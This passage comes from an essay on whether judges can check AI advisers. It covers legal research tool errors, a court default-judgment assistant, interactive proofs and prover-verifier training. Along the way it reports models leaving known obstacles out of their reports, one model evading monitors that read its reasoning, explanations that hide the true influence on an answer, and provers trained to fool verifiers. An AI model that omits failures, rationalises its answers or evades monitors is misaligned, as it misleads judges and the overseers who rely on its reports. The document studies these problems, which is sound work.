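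A model can also leave out what went wrong during a task. In November 2026, OpenAI found that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (relayed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A missing file is one such obstacle. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, additional instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

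This may matter more to a judge than an unmentioned professor. Suppose a model is reconciling the payments in a case like *Masina*, fails to open the March bank statement, and doesn't report the failure. Every line of its table may still be correct and every reason sound. Since instructions helped in Codex, it seems worth telling an adviser to list every document it could not read. Someone still has to compare that list with the file's index, because a model that omits an obstacle from its report may also omit it from the list.

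Mowshowitz also reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He accepts that monitors can still catch some sabotage, but expects that they will soon have little value where they matter most.

### Follow-up questions

A judge who suspects that a chatbot has left something out can ask it, but the same process that produced the original reasons also produces the reply, as happened in *Mavundla*. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although a hint had demonstrably changed their answers. The account of carrying the 1 was also a reply to a follow-up question.

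Pressing a model harder may also make it give up a correct answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten language models questions and then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%.

Some withdrawals are useful, since challenges may make an adviser withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time and, when challenged, withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it withdraws 12 wrong ones and 32 right ones, so nearly three-quarters of the withdrawn answers were correct. If the judge decides those 44 cases unaided and is right 75% of the time, team accuracy is 81%, one point higher than if she had accepted every answer unchallenged. Current models probably withdraw fewer answers than the ones in the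 experiment, but challenging a model that never withdraws an answer gives her no information.

A judge can learn more by starting a second conversation than by extending the first. If she wrote, "The bank seems to have credited these payments, please confirm," she suggested an answer to the model. In the second conversation, she can suggest the opposite answer or none. If the model's answer changes, her wording probably influenced it, whatever reasons the model gave.

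In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, decided in May 2024, a landscaper whose insurance covered landscaping had installed an in-ground trampoline. Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether installing the trampoline counted. It answered that it did, and Google's chatbot Bard gave the same answer. The court decided the appeal on another ground, so Newsom described the exercise in a separate opinion and suggested that such tools might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words.

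Newsom went further that September in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the length of his sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked three chatbots ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means. The 30 replies varied in wording and length but were similar in substance. He thought the variation supported the method, because people asked about a common phrase would also word their answers differently.

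If all 30 replies mean the same thing, the chatbots would probably give a reply with a different meaning less than 10% of the time. That figure measures consistency. Three models that learned from much of the same text may share a mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 30 independent witnesses.

Newsom's question suits the method unusually well because he wanted to know how people use a phrase, and the models were trained on an enormous amount of what people write. Their answers are therefore some evidence of usage, even if the reasons they give are made up. If he had asked the chatbots 30 times whether the bank credited Masina's payment in March, he would have learned only how they answer that question.

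### Whether the true reasons matter

Fok and Weld regard faithfulness as largely irrelevant to a person deciding a single case, and the example of 36 plus 59 supports their view. Courts already treat lawyers' arguments this way. A lawyer argues for a bank because the bank hired her, but her brief never gives that as a reason. The judge doesn't mind, because he can read the statute and check whether the argument holds.

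The comparison works as long as the reasons settle the question. But many decisions leave room for choice, and there may be true and relevant reasons on both sides. Suppose two defendants have the same record, steady jobs and two missed court dates each. An adviser recommends cash bail for one, citing the missed dates, and release for the other, citing his job. A judge who sees only one of the files can verify every fact in the advice and find nothing wrong. If the adviser treated the men differently because of their names or neighbourhoods, that was unjust, but neither set of reasons would reveal it.

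Turpin and colleagues produced almost this situation. They gave models short stories about two people who differed in, for example, race, and asked which of them had done something discreditable. Each story included weak evidence about both people, which the researchers swapped in a second version. A model that relied on the evidence should have switched its answer, but the models often chose the person who fitted the stereotype both times. Their explanations, which did not mention race, gave weight to the evidence in one version and dismissed it in the other.

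The law on government decisions partly supports each side. US agencies must give reasons and keep a record of the evidence, partly so that courts can oversee experts whose work they could not do themselves. But Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, observes that when courts look at the substance of a decision, they often ask whether it was plausible rather than correct. A language model can meet that standard with reasons that had no influence on its answer, probably more easily than most officials can.

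Courts sometimes insist on the real reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census because it needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The US Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before the commerce secretary could support his decision, but sent the matter back because the record showed that the stated reason was contrived. By Fok and Weld's standard, his justification was adequate. The court wanted to know why he had acted, since neither judges nor the public can hold an official to reasons he made up.

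The challengers in that case had internal documents that showed how the decision was made. For a language model, the closest equivalent is a record of how it behaves when someone changes the inputs. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. Courts would then rely somewhat less on the written reasons, which seems right given how little those reasons reveal about what caused the model's advice.

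Fok and Weld's view holds for a judge who only needs to know whether an argument is sound, but not for a defendant, who is entitled to a decision that did not depend on his name, or for anyone responsible for thousands of such decisions. The defendant and the person responsible both need to know what determined the advice, and asking the model is a poor way to find out.

Human judges' reasons are open to the same doubt. In 1929, the US federal judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote that he decided hard cases by waiting for a hunch, then wrote the opinion to justify it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) effectively ran a hint test on shoppers by asking them to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it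 had influenced them. In an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave longer sentences, an influence that a court's written reasons would be unlikely to mention.

Writing reasons can nevertheless change a judge's mind. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning the argument they had in mind fails when they try to write it down, so they decide the other way. This resembles the working a model does before it answers. A judge who reaches a decision and then has a chatbot draft the reasons loses this check, because the chatbot will nearly always produce the opinion.

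Researchers can give a model the same case file a thousand times, changing only the defendant's name, without earlier runs affecting later ones. Nobody can run this experiment on a judge, who would remember the case.

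## Quotations and citations from the case file

Stanford researchers Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment of this kind in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They tested the Default Assistant, an adviser they built for a court, by running each of 155 debt-collection files eight times and changing only the defendant's name to suggest a different race or gender. The adviser's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. One likely reason is that it answers narrow factual questions and bases its answers on passages quoted from the file.

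Quotations and citations let a judge check factual claims against the case file, which written reasons alone do not. A judge who reads that a borrower made his last payment in December 2022, for example, can open the cited page and see whether the date is there.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment, which usually gives the plaintiff what it asked for without a trial. Defendants respond in 6% of debt-collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When the defendant isn't there to point out faults in the paperwork, the court's staff have to find them. They receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each, although an average file has about 55 pages.

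Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts from lenders. California law requires them to document, among other things, the date of the last payment, the balance when the lender wrote off the debt, and every company that has owned the debt since.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a debt buyer's request. By their count, the court should have refused 4% outright, for instance because the claim was too old, and reduced the amount in 10%. In another 32%, it should have required the plaintiff to amend its complaint first. In an earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues examined 100 judgments and found four that the court should have refused, four that it should have reduced and 37 that needed amendment. The court seems to refuse almost no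 requests. It granted all 92 in a random sample, including six with defects serious enough to rule out judgment.

### Finding the quotation before writing the answer

The assistant splits each legal requirement into smaller questions. For the time limit on old debts, it asks whether the complaint states the date of the last payment, whether a sworn declaration supports that date, and whether the plaintiff sued within four years of it. It then handles each question in four steps.

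1. Software converts the scanned file to text, and a search program retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that best match the question.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts the sentences and tables it needs to answer.
3. A matching program looks for each extract in the original file. It ignores differences in spacing and tolerates small differences in wording, then replaces the model's version with the text in the file. It drops any extract that it cannot find.
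4. The language model receives the remaining extracts and writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

The reviewer sees the recommendation, the explanation and the quotations, and can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

Other systems write the answer and its citations together, or write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Sources found afterwards have the same weakness as reasons that a model writes after its answer. Worledge and colleagues cite research by Slobodkin and colleagues in which selecting the evidence first led to fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and citations together.

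The third step is the most useful one for a court because it relies on plain text matching. Sounding convincing doesn't help an invented sentence match anything in the file. But this guarantee covers only the quotations. The model writes the explanation freely in the fourth step and may misdescribe them. The guarantee also depends on the conversion to text. If the software misreads a faded 2019 as 2022, the quotation will probably match the misread text, so the reviewer should check the image of the page as well as the typed quotation.

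A highlighted passage resembles the path drawn through Fok and Weld's maze, because it lets the reader check a payment date on one page in a few seconds instead of searching 55 pages for it.

### The trial with law students

Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant on 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training from people familiar with the court's procedure. Each student reviewed 12 cases against a checklist of seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. One group worked unaided, and the other saw the assistant's recommendations and quotations. Across 204 case reviews in each group, the assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%, or about 13 seconds.

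| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Together | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when written off | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
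| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The time savings mostly fit the idea that an explanation helps when checking is easier than searching. The assistant saved the most time on facts that could be anywhere in the file. It saved less on the proof of agreement, because that is in one predictable place, and on the chain of ownership, because that takes some reasoning even after the reviewer has found the documents.

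Students and the assistant together did better than either alone on six of the seven requirements. Earlier experiments rarely achieved such complementary performance, but the margins over the assistant alone are small and not statistically significant. On the last payment date, students would have reached about 97% if they had rejected every wrong recommendation and no right ones, and then answered the rejected cases as well as unaided students usually do. They reached 88%. Some of the shortfall came from over-reliance, as students accepted a few of the assistant's mistakes that unaided students had avoided, though they caught most of them. Some may also come from errors in the answer key, which was a majority vote of three research assistants. Before the vote, pairs of them had agreed on this requirement only 88% of the time.

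The published rates imply that, for the last payment date, unaided students wrongly rejected about 42 valid cases and missed 3 of the 32 real defects, while students with the assistant wrongly rejected about 23 and missed one. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from rejecting fewer valid claims, which mainly helps debt buyers. The court has the opposite problem of letting defective claims through, so the gain there could be larger or smaller than in the trial, and would probably be of a different kind.

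Recall, the share of real defects that reviewers catch, matters more to defendants than accuracy. When the amount requested exceeded the amount in the complaint, or the request had a similar inconsistency, unaided students caught 11 of 18 defects and assisted students caught 17. Accuracy on this requirement hardly rose because the assisted students also rejected a few more valid requests. On the debtor's address, however, recall fell with assistance, from 13 of 19 defects to 12.

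The earlier version of the paper had 217 reviews per group and reported a 4.9-point gain in accuracy. In that version, recall fell on two requirements, from 0.75 to 0.67 for the address and from 0.82 to 0.76 for the written-off balance. In the revised version, recall for the balance rose from 0.79 to 0.86. These differences are one or two cases, so the trial gives no good evidence that the assistant makes people miss defects, but it can't rule that out.

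The trial also can't show how much the quotations helped, because no group received recommendations without them. The assistant alone was more accurate than the students on every requirement, so students would also have improved by agreeing with recommendations that had no quotations. Nielsen and colleagues, whom the paper cites, came closer to isolating the effect in an experiment with 206 law students reading legal complaints. AI highlighting of the original text cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

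Law students with ten minutes and a checklist may perform differently from court staff with four minutes and months of experience. Stanford University (2026) reported in August that the team was piloting and evaluating the assistant, and the researchers plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court.

### A true quotation that misleads

Suppose a debt buyer sues on June 10, 2024. The assistant quotes page 2 of the complaint and a sworn declaration, which both give March 3, 2021 as the date of the last payment. That is three years and three months before the lawsuit, within the four-year limit, so the assistant writes "Satisfied". The reviewer opens both pages and finds the sentences exactly as quoted.

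The account history on page 31 lists a $50 payment on March 3, 2021, and a reversal five days later, because the borrower's bank had returned the payment. The last payment that went through was on January 14, 2020, so the time limit ran out on January 14, 2024. The plaintiff sued almost five months too late.

Every quotation in this invented case is genuine and the subtraction is correct. If the search program retrieved ten pages and missed page 31, the language model had no information about the reversal. If page 31 was retrieved, the model may have left it out because the two sentences already answered the question. Either way, a reviewer who checks only what the assistant quotes will approve the claim.

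She would do better to ask for the complete list of account entries since the start of 2020, where a reversal would be easy to see. Knowing which pages the search program retrieved would also help. Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates* argues that a court should be able to see what such a system reviewed and why it did or did not flag an issue. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar approach to summaries of witness testimony, pointing out both omissions and unsupported claims to the reviewer.

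"Not Satisfied" is harder to support than "Satisfied", just as it is harder to show that a maze has no way out than to show a path through it. If no declaration confirms the debtor's address, there is no sentence to highlight as evidence.

Figures can mislead by omission. A summary of Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that AI-supported review in Los Angeles can reduce errors by 53% and time by 33%. Both numbers appear in the earlier version of the paper, but each is the largest statistically significant reduction for a single requirement. The 53% is for the written-off balance and the 33% is for the last payment date. Across all seven requirements, errors fell by about 40% and time by about 26%.

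### Missing laws, dead laws and wrong inferences

Omission is at least as serious when the adviser searches the law instead of a case file. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, asked two commercial tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the US states and compared the answers with a survey that government attorneys spend more than six months compiling. Lexis+ AI was right 64% of the time and found only 29% of the provisions in the survey. For example, it left Alabama off its list of states that can recover food-stamp overpayments from unemployment benefits, although Alabama has a law allowing this. A reader of the list would have had no citation to open and no reason to suspect a gap. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions, but it answered yes so often that it was right only 58% of the time.

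The researchers also tested STARA, a tool that some of them had helped to develop. It reported 181 provisions that were absent from the attorneys' survey. Each came with a citation, so the researchers could look them all up, and they found that 135 were real laws the attorneys had missed. The citations could not reveal what STARA itself had missed, and the researchers knew of 69 such provisions only because the attorneys had found them.

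A quotation from a statute may also be accurate but out of date. When asked how Michigan calculates weekly benefits, STARA quoted a section of the state's code that sets them at 67% of average after-tax wages. That section is still in the code but applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. Precedents can be out of date too, but the warning is in a different document. In 2024, Lexis+ AI presented a standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current, two years after the US Supreme Court had overruled that case. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* relays a stranger example, in which the tool described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

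Even a current and complete passage may not support the conclusion. Westlaw AI repeatedly cited laws on deducting child support from unemployment benefits as if they allowed deductions for food-stamp debts. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking such tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer might sound reasonable and cite a real case that did not support it. The defender found this out by reading the case, which takes much longer than confirming that it exists.

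The Default Assistant avoids some of these difficulties because the court and the researchers settled the legal requirements in advance. It searches one file for facts that a lawyer has already decided matter. This works for debt cases that all raise the same seven questions, but nobody can write such a list beforehand for a dispute over what the law is.

### Two orders from the summer of 2025

A search can expose an entirely invented case, like those reportedly cited in the Quebec judgment, because the case won't turn up. Two American federal judges issued orders in which many of the errors were harder to spot.

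On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, listed the faults the company's lawyers had found. The opinion contained quotations that were not in the decisions it cited, and stated that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed. It also attributed to the defendants two statements they denied making, including one that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". In his reply, Neals (2025) explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of his chambers, and that an early draft had gone onto the public record by mistake before anyone checked its citations.

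Three weeks after that opinion, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, his order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the law, and referred to four people who did not appear in the case. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather information from the public record of the case. Here too, an early draft had not gone through the usual review.

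In both cases the lawyers noticed the errors, and the judges withdrew the orders within days of hearing about them. Lawyers can catch such errors when they represent an active opponent, but in a Los Angeles default case there is usually nobody to write to the judge about them.

A matching program like the assistant's third step would have caught the false quotations in both orders. It would have missed the reversed outcomes in the CorMedix opinion, because these were described rather than quoted, and finding them required someone to read how the cited cases ended.

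Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and requires staff to attach a Westlaw printout of each cited case. The printouts make it very difficult to cite a case that doesn't exist, and whoever checks the quotations can compare them with the original text. But the worst errors in his own order were about the parties and the facts, which the printouts would not have exposed. To catch those errors quickly, a reviewer would also need a page reference to the case file for each factual statement.

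### How often legal research tools are wrong

The best-known figures are from 2024 and already old. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. These tools search a legal database and pass the results to a language model, a method some providers had advertised as eliminating made-up answers. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. By this definition, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without a database.

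The companies have since released new products, which also make errors. beSpacific's *Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* notes that in April 2026 a US appeals court found mistakes in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer assistant. The figures from Afane and colleagues, published in March 2026, are the most recent here for commercial tools, but they come from one unusually intricate area of law, so they don't establish a decline since 2024.

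In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems from two search programs and four language models, then tested them on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support, depending on the system and the body of law. The best system used GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken.

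That system's results also show why one error rate is not enough. On data protection law, 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but 20% of its answers contained an unsupported claim, because the average answer made 18 claims. If each claim independently has a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one of 18 is unsupported is 1 − 0.985^18, or about 24%. A judge's risk of relying on an unsupported claim therefore rises from 1.5% to 20% if she adopts a whole answer instead of one fact from it, which is another reason to prefer short advice.

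Questions with a false assumption caused especially many errors when legal experts wrote them. If a judge asks which exception applies when none does, the AI may give a well-cited answer about an exception.

All these rates need a human comparison. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. According to a company announcement on Business Wire, one product, Alexi, was 80% accurate, and the lawyers were 71% accurate. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four products, including ordinary ChatGPT, scored within four points of each other. A judge who distrusts a tool because it is wrong a fifth of the time should therefore compare its error rate with her clerk's.

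Models that answer from memory tend to be worse at citing precedents than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of references to precedents were wrong, compared with 14.8% of references to statutes. The results include OpenAI's o3, an older model.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting tasks to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early versions invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so there is more to check and each check takes longer. The researchers know of over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

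They also tested whether AI can do the checking. They took excerpts from real briefs written before chatbots were common, planted errors in half of them, and added a set of case summaries written by language models. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering. In real filings, where errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

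The checkers also mistakenly flagged some genuine cases that were missing from CourtListener, the free database they searched. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models, flagged 65.9% of these as errors, while GPT-5 looked for other sources and flagged 25%. A clerk who can't find a citation in a free database could easily make the same mistake.

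## Proofs that a weaker checker can verify

A single quotation cannot show a judge that a file contains no further payments. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied interactive proofs, in which a checker with little time or skill tests such claims by questioning a far more capable party she does not trust. The University of Ottawa lecture notes *CSI 5138* (2023) present this as complexity theory's version of cross-examination.

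### Two balls

Suppose an adviser tells a colour-blind judge that two balls, which look identical to her, have different colours. She puts them behind her back, randomly decides whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the adviser whether she did.

If the colours differ, an adviser with normal sight gets this right every time. If they are the same, the adviser can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right in each round. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. The judge can therefore become almost certain that the colours differ without seeing the difference.

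The judge in *Mavundla* also asked a follow-up question, but ChatGPT could answer "yes" whether or not the case existed. In the ball test, the judge knows the right answer and the adviser can work it out only if the balls differ, so sounding confident doesn't help. The test works only if the adviser can't see what the judge does, so a mirror behind the judge would ruin it. It also shows only that the adviser can tell the balls apart, and a scratch on one of them would be enough for that.

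The figure of 1/1024 is the probability of ten correct answers if the balls are the same colour, not the probability that they are the same colour. If the judge thought beforehand that they were 99.9% likely to be the same colour, she should still think it about 49% likely after ten correct answers.

### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists call the party making the claim the prover and the checker the verifier. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, open their chapter on the subject with a quotation that asks for two things: that a true theorem can be proved, and that a false one cannot. The first is completeness and the second is soundness. Let *x* be the claim, *V* the verifier, *P* an honest prover and *P*\* any prover at all:

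completeness: if x is true, Pr[V accepts x after questioning P] ≥ c

soundness: if x is false, Pr[V accepts x after questioning P\*] ≤ s, for every P\*

In the ball test with ten rounds, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1/1024. In the earlier formula for team accuracy, the rate *d* at which such a check catches wrong advice is at least 1 − *s*, and the rate *f* at which it rejects good advice is at most 1 − *c*.

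Experiments on explanations measured how often people caught the wrong answers that an AI happened to give. But soundness has to hold for the most misleading answers possible, from a prover that knows the verifier's method and has unlimited computing power. Training the adviser to be more persuasive therefore does not weaken a sound check.

### What questioning adds

How much a verifier can check depends on what she receives. In each row of this table she must work quickly, meaning that her work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

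| What the verifier receives | Class | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed certificate | NP | Questions where every "yes" has a short proof that she can check quickly |
| Answers from one prover | PSPACE | Questions a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes |
| Answers from two provers who cannot communicate | NEXP | Questions where the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long, far too long for her to read |

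*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an NP proof to a proof in a book, where the reader cannot ask for clarification. Adi Shamir completed the proof of the second row in 1992, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a review of verified computation. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody had proved it when these sources appeared.

PSPACE includes many questions for which a "no" answer has no known short certificate. *Interactive Proofs*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a logical formula that has no solution. A formula with 100 yes-or-no variables has 2^100 possible assignments, so the verifier cannot try them all. Instead, she rewrites the formula as a polynomial that equals 1 for every assignment that solves it and 0 for every other. The claim that the formula has no solution then becomes the claim that the polynomial's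 values over all 2^100 assignments add up to 0.

The prover adds up this sum over the other 99 variables and sends the result as a polynomial in the first. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. She then picks a random number for the first variable and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value at that number in the same way, using the second variable. After 100 rounds every variable has a number, and she can calculate the last value herself.

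A prover who lies about the total has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *k* agree at no more than *k* points, so the wrong one almost certainly gives a wrong value at a number picked at random from a huge range. The prover then has to lie about that value too, and so on until the verifier catches the lie with its own calculation.

A checker can verify more with two provers than with one, for much the same reason that detectives question suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may agree on a story beforehand, but neither hears what the other is asked. Two copies of the same AI could therefore serve as the provers, provided they cannot exchange messages during the questioning.

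These theorems show that a suitable prover could convince the verifier, not that any existing AI could. For the hardest problems in these classes, the prover would need more computing power than anyone has.

### Where a human judge falls short

In the theory, the verifier never makes a mistake and the honest prover always gives an adequate answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random and comparing each with the records. The same method can be applied to a table of 100 payments, as in *Masina*.

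Let *q* be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the judge carries out correctly, and *r* the chance that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

1 − r(1 − q)

If one row in 100 is wrong and she picks rows at random, *q* is 0.99. Suppose she rejects the table after any failed check and wants to accept a false table at most 5% of the time. If the adviser always supplies the right records, the numbers are as follows.

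| How a false claim would be wrong | Judge's reliability (r) | Checks needed | Minimum chance that a true claim passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 row in 100 | 99% | 302 | 5% |
| 20 rows in 100 | 99% | 14 | 87% |
| 20 rows in 100 | 95% | 15 | 46% |
| Ball test | 99% | 5 | 95% |

If only one row is wrong, the judge would do better to read all 100. Random questions work well for the balls and the polynomial because a false claim there fails at least half of them. An error in an ordinary document stays in one place, so random questions can easily miss it. Each extra check also gives the judge another chance to slip and reject a true claim, though in practice she would look again at a failed row before rejecting the whole table.

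The organiser in the example writes the list of requirements before the AI says anything, so that the AI's answers cannot change what gets checked. A judge should likewise choose which payments to check from the bank statements, because the adviser's table may omit some. She can still ask about anything that looks suspicious, but Zhang and colleagues count those questions as evidence only if she mixes them with random checks in proportions she fixes beforehand.

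Splitting an argument into small steps is less reliable when each step calls for judgment. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each person saw only one step of an argument. The participants flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, one language model questioned another about its answers to difficult exam questions. Answers left unrevised after questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No human took part, and nothing guaranteed that any given question would expose a wrong answer.

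The claim must also be definitely true or false, which rules out many questions of judgment, such as whether a sentence is too harsh.

### Putting the questions into a fixed proof

A judge may want a document that anyone can check later without questioning the prover again. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to build unpredictable questions into a fixed proof. The prover writes its first message, then runs the message and the claim through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a random-looking number. That number determines the question, and the prover adds its answer to the proof. Anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the prover did not choose a convenient question.

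A dishonest prover can retry in private, which it could not do with a live questioner. It can change its first message, get a new question, and discard every failed attempt. A 1/1024 chance of success per attempt is therefore far too high, because about a thousand attempts should be enough. With a chance of 1/2^128, no computer could make enough attempts. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes the fixed versions as subject to computational hardness, so they are sound only against provers with limited computing power. The method also works only if the prover may see the question after committing itself, so it cannot convert the ball test, in which the swap must stay secret.

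A court could use a hash of the adviser's payments table to select 14 rows for a clerk to check. If 20 of the 100 rows were wrong, the clerk would miss all of them about 4% of the time. A dishonest party could keep adjusting the table's spacing and resubmitting it, which would change the hash and the rows selected, until the check missed every error. This would take about 23 tries on average. It would be safer for the clerk to pick the rows at random after the party files the table.

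### Training a model to be checkable

Computer scientists designed the methods above by hand for problems with an exact structure. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to have two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, learn such a method. They rewarded the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answered "yes", even if "yes" was wrong.

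They proved that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, since the verifier would learn to use any information against it. If the verifier commits first to a rule that only true claims can satisfy, the prover's best choice is to supply real proofs. The judge in *Bayesian Persuasion* similarly gained by committing to a standard of proof in advance.

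In one experiment, the networks had to find the colour of a small plus sign in an image of 10 by 10 squares. The verifier could see only part of the image, so the prover's messages told it where to look. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. Every "yes" from the verifier was still correct, and 99% were correct when the researchers instead optimised the messages directly. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover ended up with no correct "yes" at all, because it had learned to trust the prover's messages.

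Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to written solutions of grade-school mathematics problems. They first trained a GPT-4-family model only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. They then trained a prover in two roles against a much smaller verifier. They rewarded the prover in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, they trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions.

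This made the helpful solutions easier to follow, but their accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This loss, known as the legibility tax, may be worth accepting. In the earlier formula, a person who is right 75% of the time alone and uses the "good" check reaches 86% with an adviser that is right 60% of the time. She reaches only 80% by blindly following an adviser that is right 80% of the time but that she cannot check.

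In the human evaluation, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgments. As the helpful prover's training went on, the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, although it solved many more problems. This is good evidence that writing solutions for a small model to check can also help people check them.

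It is not evidence of soundness, however, because the wrong solutions in this evaluation were the helpful prover's mistakes, not attempts to mislead. Deliberately misleading solutions appeared only in a pilot with ten people, who became worse at catching them as the models' training progressed. The pilot was flawed because the participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired along the way. Still, the result is unsurprising, because only the verifier had been trained against the sneaky prover.

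Training worked with a verifier about a thousandth the size of the prover, but became unstable with one ten times smaller still. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. All the training relied on problems with known answers.

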